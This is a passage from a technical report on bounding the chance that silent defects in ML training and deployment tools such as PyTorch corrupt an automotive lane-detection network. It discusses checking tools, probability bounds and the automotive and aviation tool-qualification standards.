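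Jiang and colleagues reproduced 20 real silent errors, about 60% of them caused by frameworks. TrainCheck caught 18, each within one training step of the fault taking effect. Conventional monitors of loss, accuracy and gradient size caught two, both in runs where the model had stopped learning entirely. Of the two errors TrainCheck missed, one ended training too early, although every step was correct, and the other corrupted a checkpoint while the program was saving it. The second would concern the lane-detection supplier, which converts the checkpoint for use in the car.

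How many errors TrainCheck catches depends on the examples it learns its rules from. Of the 18 detectable errors, rules from two correct runs of the same program with different settings caught 91% on average, while rules from five randomly chosen tutorials caught 76%. One error involved a feature that appeared in only one of the 15 available tutorials. If the examples ran on the same faulty framework, TrainCheck may learn the fault as normal behaviour.

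TrainCheck interferes with torch.compile and monitors only Python code, so it cannot examine compiled calculations or the libraries below them. To save space, it records a short fingerprint of each array instead of the numbers, so it can check whether two arrays are equal but not whether their values are reasonable. If every GPU held the same gradient, but eight times too large, a rule that the copies must agree would not detect the error.

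### Proving that a parallel plan matches the model

When a job runs on many GPUs, the framework has to split the calculation and put the pieces back together, and faults in this step are often silent. *TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool of the same name that applies translation validation to training by proving that the split calculation is equivalent to the original.

TrainVerify takes two descriptions of a training step, one written as if for a single enormous processor and one for the real cluster. It replaces all numbers with symbols. If two GPUs each compute part of a gradient, the single-processor version gives a gradient g and the cluster version gives parts r₁ and r₂. An automatic solver must then prove, for all possible inputs, that

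g = r₁ + r₂

and that each GPU ends up with the sum. If a communication step is missing, each GPU keeps only its own part, and the proof fails.

The formulas for a large model would be too long to work with, so TrainVerify proves the equivalence one stage at a time and shrinks the arrays. Lu and colleagues show that a proof for small arrays extends to large ones because most operations repeat the same formula at every position. The largest plans, including one for Llama 3 with 405 billion weights on 8,192 GPUs and one for DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion on 2,048, took eight to nine hours to verify. TrainVerify also flagged all 14 real bugs that Lu and colleagues reproduced.

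The proof does not cover the code that carries out the plan on each GPU, the communication libraries, rounding or the handling of memory buffers. Lu and colleagues rewrote 40 operations by hand in symbolic form, so a mistake in any of them could invalidate a proof. They also reconstruct the gradient calculation from PyTorch's rules, so the proof would not reveal a bug in PyTorch's own gradient code. Finally, nnScaler produces the single-processor description and also plans the parallel version. If it translated the engineers' code incorrectly in the same way both times, the two descriptions would still match.

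### Checking general properties of training

Other tools check properties that any healthy training run should have. *TFCheck* (Ben Braiek and Khomh, 2019) lists such properties with numerical limits. Every trainable weight must change after a training step, and the average size of the changes should be between 0.01% and 10% of the average size of the weights. A neuron that always outputs zero is useless, and many such neurons indicate a problem.

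Ben Braiek and Khomh (2022), in *Testing Feedforward Neural Networks Training Programs*, extended the approach in their tool TheDeepChecker, which runs checks before, during and after training. One check before training concerns the starting loss. If the task is to decide whether each pixel belongs to a lane marking, an untrained network should do no better than guess, so its average loss should be about ln 2, or 0.69. A very different value suggests an error in the loss or the starting weights. They tested the tool on 20 real faulty programs and on artificial ones, and it found more kinds of bug than Amazon's commercial debugger.

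These checks need no reference, but they are coarse. With the simplest optimizer, a gradient eight times too large makes each weight change eight times too large, so a change of 0.1% of the weights' size would become 0.8%, still well inside the limits. Ben Braiek and Khomh also designed the checks to find mistakes in how engineers combine the library's mathematical functions, and they assume the functions themselves are mostly right.

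Checking a more specific property can find real defects in published code. A network's output for one image usually should not depend on the other images in the batch. *torchtest2* reports that checking for this exposed a bug in GCViT, an image network from a popular public library. With such a bug, accuracy that a supplier measured in batches might not hold in a car, which processes images one at a time.

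### Testing the final network on held-out data

Every supplier will test the finished network on images it did not use for training. The great advantage of this test is that it covers the effects of all the tools at once.

Suppose the supplier requires 97% accuracy, and a defect in training lowers a network's accuracy from 98.5% to 97.3%. The network still passes. The safety argument only needs a network that meets the requirement, so the defect is acceptable if the test measures everything that matters for safety. But if wet roads at night make up 2% of the test images, the overall loss of 1.2 points could mean that accuracy on those roads has fallen by 60 points.

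The supplier also cannot tell from the score that anything went wrong. Wen and colleagues cite an experiment in which identical training runs, with the same random seeds, differed in accuracy by up to 2.9 points. Ben Braiek and Khomh conclude that scores on held-out data cannot distinguish models trained by correct programs from models trained by faulty ones. They cite a study by D'Amour and colleagues in which models with equally good scores on such data behaved very differently in real use.

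A defect in the evaluation code can also hide one in training. If the framework's image-loading routine shifts every picture a few pixels to the left, the network learns to compensate. The evaluation uses the same routine, so the score is excellent. In the car, other software prepares the images without the shift, and every lane position is slightly wrong. The supplier can guard against this by running the final test on the car's hardware with the car's camera software, and by calculating the score with a short separate program.

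### How much a check misses

The main objection to relying on output checks is that a check's miss rate also needs evidence. A TD1 rating does not include this rate, but the supplier still has to justify it.

The published results support only modest claims about detection rates. TrainCheck caught 18 of 20 errors, which gives a 95% interval of 3% to 30% for the share it misses. TrainVerify caught 14 of 14, but the upper bound on its miss rate is still 19%. Both tools were tested on known bugs, and the 14 were of the types that TrainVerify can detect. A supplier can measure its own checks by injecting faults, but these may not resemble real ones.

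Checks also tend to share libraries with the tool, just as two frameworks do with each other. Wen and colleagues avoid this by running their reference on an ordinary processor at full precision. But some frameworks use the same public code as the reference for a new model's layers, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their check cannot detect a bug in that code.

Checking the model independently leads towards an endless regress. The supplier does it because it cannot show that the tool is reliable enough, but must then show that the checker is reliable. Multiplying the failure rates of the tool and the checker does not solve this, because jobs that are difficult for one may also be difficult for the other, as Eckhardt and Lee showed for separately written programs.

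### The possibly perfect checker

Bev Littlewood and John Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems…*, propose estimating the probability that the simpler of two systems, which they call "possibly perfect", is in fact imperfect, meaning that it would fail on at least one of the cases it could ever meet. A checker of a few hundred lines may well contain no faults, which is not plausible for PyTorch.

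Let p_A be the chance that the tool produces a harmful wrong result in a random use, and p_B the chance that the checker is imperfect. A perfect checker catches everything, so a wrong result can get through only if the tool fails and the checker is imperfect. Even if an imperfect checker misses every error the tool makes, the chance of an undetected error is at most

p_A × p_B.

Multiplication is legitimate here because perfection does not vary from job to job. A difficult job makes the tool more likely to fail, but it cannot turn a perfect checker into an imperfect one. Suppose the supplier has 60 clean, fully checked uses of its converter, which bounds p_A at 3/60, or 0.05. If an assessor gives the checker a 2% chance of being imperfect, the bound is

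0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001.

The converter's own record would have needed 3,000 clean uses to support the same figure.

The result holds only under demanding conditions. A checking program can be perfect only if a correct output is completely defined, as it is when the program compares two weight files bit by bit. Neither a comparison of outputs on 3,000 images nor an accuracy test meets this condition, because even flawless code would miss an error on an image outside the test set.

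The checker also has to be simple enough for people to prove correct or inspect thoroughly, and it must not depend on the tool it checks. A weight comparison that reads its files through PyTorch's loading code can be affected by faults in that code. TrainVerify has about 6,000 lines of code and relies on a large general-purpose solver, so a claim that it is perfect would be hard to support. With a solver that wrote out each proof for a small separate program to verify, much less code would have to be perfect.

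The value of p_B is a judgement. There is only one checker, so nobody can count how often it turns out to be perfect, and the assessor has to rely on proofs, reviews and tests. The assessor's doubts about the tool and the checker may also be linked. If both teams misunderstood the file format in the same way, the tool would be wrong and the checker would accept its output. Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by setting aside a probability C that such a shared problem makes both worthless. The bound becomes

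C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B.

With C at 0.001, the supplier's bound doubles to about 0.002, and improving the converter or the checker cannot bring it below 0.001.

The supplier can use this argument for loading, saving and converting weights at unchanged precision, where the correct output is known exactly. The argument may also cover part of compilation if a small program can verify the proof that the compiled model is equivalent to the original. No such checker exists for training as a whole, because nobody can write a complete test of whether a correct framework would have produced the same weights.

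## Combining the evidence in the safety argument

A supplier with a usage record, an injection experiment and a set of output checks still has to combine them into one argument that an assessor will accept. The standards leave a lot of freedom in how to do this. As of the end of 2026, no car or aircraft standard appears to require a numerical silent-defect rate for a training tool.

### Automotive standards at the end of 2026

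The 2018 edition of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* is still in force. Its clause on software tools offers four ways to qualify a tool at TCL2 or TCL3. TASKING, which sells compilers for car electronics, reproduces the recommendations for each ASIL:

| Method | ASIL A and B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Increased confidence from use | Highly recommended | Highly recommended at TCL2, recommended at TCL3 | Recommended |
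| Evaluation of the tool's development process | Highly recommended | Highly recommended at TCL2, recommended at TCL3 | Recommended |
| Validation of the tool | Recommended | Recommended at TCL2, highly recommended at TCL3 | Highly recommended |
| Development to a safety standard | Recommended | Recommended at TCL2, highly recommended at TCL3 | Highly recommended |

None of these qualification methods involves a defect rate. The best one depends on the hazard. Guo assumes ASIL B for a lane-keeping function. At that level, a record of comparable use is one of the two preferred methods, so a PyTorch usage record could count towards qualification. For an ASIL D function, the supplier would do better to validate PyTorch for its own use.

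On 14 October 2026 ISO opened a 12-week ballot on a draft of the next edition of ISO 26262, whose scope still includes confidence in software tools. UL Solutions' *What to Expect With Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) predicted that the edition would be published in 2027 and that its part on software development would be adapted to machine learning.

ISO's separate specification for AI in cars, ISO/PAS 8800 *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), contains a clause on confidence in AI development frameworks. According to its introduction, nobody can write detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk, because AI has so many uses and changes so fast. The specification instead gives principles for an argument that each project writes for itself. It discusses quantitative targets in the chapter on the argument for the AI system, not in the clause on frameworks. ISO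 has marked the specification for revision, and in October 2026 it registered the first parts of a full ISO 8800 series. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* is to contain the general requirements.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers AI in safety functions in all industries. India adopted it unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The technical report lists PyTorch, TensorFlow, several compilers and NVIDIA's cuDNN library among the elements that a safety analysis must cover. It considers existing standards adequate for the software that translates a network into executable code, but usually not for the trained network itself. It notes that developers train networks with uncertified software such as TensorFlow but can convert them for use with NVIDIA's TensorRT, which is certified. A certificate may help, but Bagnara dismisses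 talk of "certified tools" as marketing, because the user remains responsible for qualifying a tool for each use.

TR 5469 is a technical report and contains no requirements, but its successor, TS 22440, will contain some. *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry from the German standards body DIN, describes Part 1 as requirements for use alongside existing safety standards. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes Part 2 as guidance. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* will contain examples, and voting on its committee draft closed in April 2026.

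The absence of a defect rate reflects how safety engineers usually work. *AI & Safety in Automotive Applications* (O'Brien, 2025) describes a consensus that engineers analyse hardware quantitatively and software qualitatively. Trained networks are an exception, since ISO/PAS 8800 relies on statistical tests to show that they perform well enough. According to O'Brien, the industry has not yet agreed how a company should show that it has reduced AI risk to an acceptable level. An assessor therefore has no official threshold for a figure such as 10⁻³, and the supplier has to justify both the figure and the target.

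### Aviation standards

In aviation, DO-178C requires a company to qualify a tool if it replaces, reduces or automates a required activity and nobody verifies the result. DO-330, published in 2011, sets the objectives for qualification at five levels, of which TQL-1 is the strictest. A tool that could introduce an error into the aircraft's software needs TQL-1 if that software is at level A, the most critical, and TQL-4 if it is at level D. A tool that could miss an error but not introduce one needs TQL-5.

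PyTorch would need TQL-3 for a level C function if nobody verified the trained network. The company would need evidence of how PyTorch's developers specified, built and tested it, and much of that evidence does not exist. DO-330 sets no failure rate that could replace this evidence.

A standard for machine learning in aircraft is close to completion. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the joint committee writing the standard, describes a draft that covers only supervised learning completed before the system enters service, and only functions no more critical than level C. An earlier ballot had drawn about 1,800 comments, and the committee hoped to publish in June 2026. As of December 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December.

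According to the presentation, a deployed model is software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. A claim that the model is corrupted with probability 10⁻³ fits poorly with this view. The committee expects numerical thresholds for how well the network performs its task, so aviation, like the car industry, uses numbers for the network's performance but not for defects in the tools.

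### The argument for one lane-detection network

Suppose the supplier has trained its network in PyTorch and compiled it for the car's chip. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe a safety case as claims, evidence and the arguments that connect them. The top claim here is that no silent tool defect has made the released network unsafe. Four narrower claims support it (the figures are invented):

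| Claim | Evidence | Upper bound | What would defeat it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PyTorch trained the network as the code specifies | 20,000 comparable runs with no reported failure, where users would have noticed and reported 5% of failures | 0.003 per release | A layer or setting missing from the record; users who notice far fewer than 5% of subtle failures |
| The exported weights equal the trained ones | 60 clean, fully checked conversions (a bound of 0.05), and a small program that compares the weights bit by bit (judged 2% likely to be imperfect) | 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001 per release | A checker that reads the files with PyTorch's code; a mistake about the file format in both converter and checker |
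| The compiled network gives the same answers as the original | 30,000 independent images on the car's chip, with no disagreement | 0.0001 per image | Unrepresentative images; a tolerance that hides the defect; a bug that appears only on later runs |
| The test results are correct | A separately written scoring program, and tests with the car's own camera software | None | A faulty image-processing routine used in both training and testing |

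The export bound is a product because a wrong file can get through only if the converter fails and the possibly perfect checker is in fact imperfect. The training and export bounds both refer to one release, so the supplier can add them to get 0.004. It cannot add the compiler's 0.0001, because that is a share of images. At 30 images a second, one disagreement in 10,000 images would mean one every five or six minutes. The supplier has to include this in the error rate it allows for the whole network and show that the car can tolerate it.

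The argument also depends on whether the files in the car are the ones the supplier tested. Comparing checksums, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents, will show whether they are. Without this simple check, a late rebuild with a different compiler version could go unnoticed and invalidate the evidence on compilation.

### Multiplying the bound by the escape probability

The training figure in the table comes from the zero-failure bound for records in which people notice only some failures:

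3 / (20,000 × 0.05) = 3 × 10⁻³.

The supplier may want to take credit for its own checks too. In the injection experiment described earlier, those checks missed 30 of 130 harmful faults, so the one-sided 95% upper limit on the escape probability is about 0.3. Multiplying the two figures gives

3 × 10⁻³ × 0.3 = 9 × 10⁻⁴,

which is conveniently just below one in 1,000.

The multiplication is correct only if the checks miss no more than 30% of the harmful changes that PyTorch's remaining defects would cause. But users have had 20,000 chances to notice these defects. Those that remain are likely to be subtle, and a change too subtle for users to notice is also likely to get past the supplier's checks. Suppose the injected faults were of two kinds:

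| Kind of fault | Share of injected faults | Failures that users notice and report | Harmful changes that the checks miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gross | 75% | 6% | 10% |
| Subtle | 25% | 2% | 90% |

On average, users report 5% of the failures and the checks miss 30% of the changes, as in the supplier's calculation. If PyTorch's own defects started with the same mix and each was active in 50 of the recorded runs, a gross defect would go unreported in those runs with probability 0.94⁵⁰, or 4.5%, and a subtle one with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%. About 73% of the unreported defects would then be subtle, and the checks would miss 68% of the changes that the unreported defects cause.

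The bound from the usage record also rises, from 3 × 10⁻³ to 4.9 × 10⁻³, because users would report only about 3% of the failures caused by this mix of defects. Multiplying the new bound by 0.68 gives 3.3 × 10⁻³. This is nearly four times the supplier's figure and higher than even the original bound, which took no credit for the checks.

If every remaining defect is subtle, the result is

3 / (20,000 × 0.02) × 0.9 ≈ 6.8 × 10⁻³.

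An assessor who does not know the mix of defects should use this last figure, because the clean record cannot rule it out. In general, the supplier should calculate the product separately for each kind of defect and use the largest result.

*A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar difficulty in systems with two channels, where the second can prevent an accident if the first fails. A hard input is likely to make both fail, so dividing a reliability target between the channels is an unsolved problem. In the supplier's argument, PyTorch's users are one channel and the project's checks are the other.

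The supplier could measure the escape probability on silent bugs that users had overlooked for a long time. TransFuzz found 23 bugs that had been in PyTorch for more than three years, but few of them could clearly harm a lane-detection network, and such a small sample would give a very wide interval. Without better data, the supplier should leave out the factor of 0.3 and defend 3 × 10⁻³, which already requires evidence that users notice at least 5% of subtle failures.

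### Confidence in the combined figure

Even if the same escape probability applied to every defect, the product would not be a 95% bound. Each bound has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 10%, and the supplier can guarantee only 90% confidence that both hold. To guarantee 95%, it could calculate each bound at 97.5% confidence. The numerator of the first bound then rises from 3 to 3.7, and the bound on the escape probability rises from 0.30 to 0.31. The product becomes 1.1 × 10⁻³, which is no longer below one in 1,000.

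If the 5% reporting share is itself a 95% lower limit from an experiment, three limits must hold at once, and the guaranteed confidence falls to 85%.

Doubts about relevance can matter more than any of this. If an assessor is 80% sure that the 20,000 runs are comparable with the project, and has no other evidence to rely on if they are not, the assessor can claim the bound with only 76% confidence (0.8 × 0.95). Collecting more runs of the same kind would not resolve the doubt about relevance.

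One mistake can also affect several pieces of evidence. A supplier might use the same injected faults to estimate how many failures users notice and how many changes its checks miss. If those faults are too easy to detect, both estimates will be too favourable. If two checks use the same library, such as cuDNN, a fault in it can make both wrong in the same way.

Experts have underestimated this kind of dependence before. Zhao and colleagues wrote in 2020 that treating tests as independent was believed to make a negligible difference when failures are rare, though they called for further, preferably conservative, studies. Salako and Zhao's 2022 work, described earlier, showed that even a small suspicion of positive correlation can eventually make confidence fall as clean tests accumulate. An assessor should therefore not treat independence as a harmless assumption just because nobody has seen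 a failure.

### An argument without a defect rate

The supplier could instead leave out the usage record and claim that its checks would detect any harmful error PyTorch made. The evidence would be the recomputed training steps, the comparison of weights, the comparison of the compiled and uncompiled networks, and the final test on the car's hardware. If the checks justify a TD1 rating, PyTorch is at TCL1 and needs no qualification.

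The supplier would then depend on the tools that do the checking. Validas, a tool qualification company, considers TCL1 realistic for training tools if there are robust, independent checks. It rates verification tools TCL3 because an error in one can hide a defect in the network. Validas has a commercial interest in finding tools to qualify, but its reasoning follows from ISO 26262, which counts failing to detect an error as a tool impact.

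A small checking program is much easier to qualify than PyTorch. For example, a program that calculates accuracy only has to count correct and incorrect answers. Validas suggests testing it on cases with known results, including cases where one of the counts is zero.

The final test is harder to defend. Guo proposes using far more than 500 images each for training and testing, to move the training tool from TD3 to TD1. If the network makes no dangerous errors, testing it on 50,000 images instead of 500 lowers the bound on its error rate from 0.6% to 0.006%. But if wet roads at night make up 1% of the images, the bound for those roads is still 0.6%. Testing on more images also doesn't measure what a correctly trained network would have scored.

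Some safety claims don't need that comparison. Zhao and colleagues base their safety argument on the probability that the network fails on a random input, whatever the cause. They divide the error into a part that no classifier could avoid, a part due to the choice of architecture, and a part due to imperfect training. A silent defect in PyTorch's gradient code would increase the part due to training, so a test of the finished network would include its effect. The result still depends on how the network is used, and Zhao and colleagues regard changes in the operational profile as a major challenge for any argument based on field testing.

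| | Argument from a defect rate | Argument from output checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it supports | Few comparable projects suffer a harmful tool defect | This network passed checks that should expose a harmful defect |
| Training | Unproved: that users would have noticed subtle failures, and that the record covers this project's settings | Unproved: that training as a whole was correct, since the checks recompute only some of its steps |
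| Deployment | Unproved: that this conversion and compilation were correct | Unproved: that the answers agree on untested images, unless the supplier has a proof of equivalence |
| Rare driving conditions | Unproved: that a defect affecting only those conditions would appear in the record | Unproved: that the tests contain enough examples of them |

Output checks are clearly better for deployment. For training, both arguments have serious gaps, and the gaps overlap. A defect that slightly worsens the network's performance on wet roads at night could escape PyTorch's users, the recomputed steps and the final test. A supplier that presents both arguments should therefore not treat them as independent.

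### Questions an assessor should ask about a quoted figure

1. What event does the figure describe? A probability per release, per training run, per generated test or per image means something different in each case.
2. Which versions, settings and hardware does it cover? "PyTorch 2" is not precise enough.
3. How many independent trials are behind it? A thousand repeats of one job may count as a single trial.
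4. Who would have noticed a failure, and how does the supplier know? The answer should be about subtle failures, not crashes.
5. Has anyone planted a wrong result to see whether the oracle detects it? If not, a clean record may only mean that the oracle doesn't work.
6. Did the supplier multiply any probabilities? If so, it should have measured each one on the cases that the previous step let through, unless it relied on a possibly perfect checker.
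7. How confident can anyone be that all the bounds hold together? Two 95% bounds guarantee 90%, and five guarantee only 75%.
8. Which assumption changes the result most? In the example, lowering the share of failures that users notice from 5% to 0.5% raises the bound from 0.003 to 0.03.
9. Which failures did the supplier leave out, and why? A failure that someone has since fixed still counts against the version in which it occurred.
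10. Would the safety argument still hold without the figure? If so, the figure adds little, and the assessor's time is better spent on the remaining evidence. If not, the answers to the other nine questions need evidence of their own.

### What to redo after a version change

Upgrading PyTorch does not affect a network that is already in cars, because its weights and compiled code stay the same. The old argument fails only when the supplier trains or compiles a network with the new software. How much work this causes depends on what has changed:

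| Change | What the supplier must redo | What it may be able to keep |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New PyTorch version, numerical library or GPU driver, followed by retraining | The count of comparable runs, the recomputed training steps, the injection experiment and all tests of the new network | Usage evidence for code that it can show is unchanged |
| New converter, compiler or chip software | The comparison of weights, the comparison of compiled and uncompiled outputs, and the final test on the chip | The training evidence |
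| New layer, numerical precision or GPU type for training, with the same software | The count of comparable runs, the recomputed steps that the change affects, and all tests of the new network | Runs in the record that already used the new setting |
| New checks or alarm limits | The injection experiment and the escape probability | The usage record |

Upgrading PyTorch weakens the usage record more than the other evidence. If the new version has only 1,000 comparable clean runs and the supplier cannot carry over any older ones, the bound rises from 0.003 to 3 / (1,000 × 0.05), or 0.06. The supplier can repeat its output checks in days or weeks, but it has to wait for other people to build up a new usage record.

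A new use can also invalidate a classification, even if the software stays the same. Siemens' *Confidence in the Use of Software Tools per ISO 26262* lists new planned uses, altered workflows and changes to a tool's existing certification as reasons to repeat the evaluation. ISO 26262 also requires a supplier to confirm that any classification or qualification it adopts from elsewhere is valid for its own project.

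The Bureau of Indian Standards' text recommends planning for changes during development. The plan should list the events that could trigger a change and the actions that follow each. The supplier then analyses the effect of each change, re-verifies the changed and affected parts, and decides whether to revalidate the whole system. For a training tool, the plan should also cover newly reported defects in old versions. If someone reports a silent bug in the PyTorch version that trained a network now on the road, the supplier must find out whether its project activated the bug. It can do this quickly only if it has kept the exact software environment, the settings and the training data.
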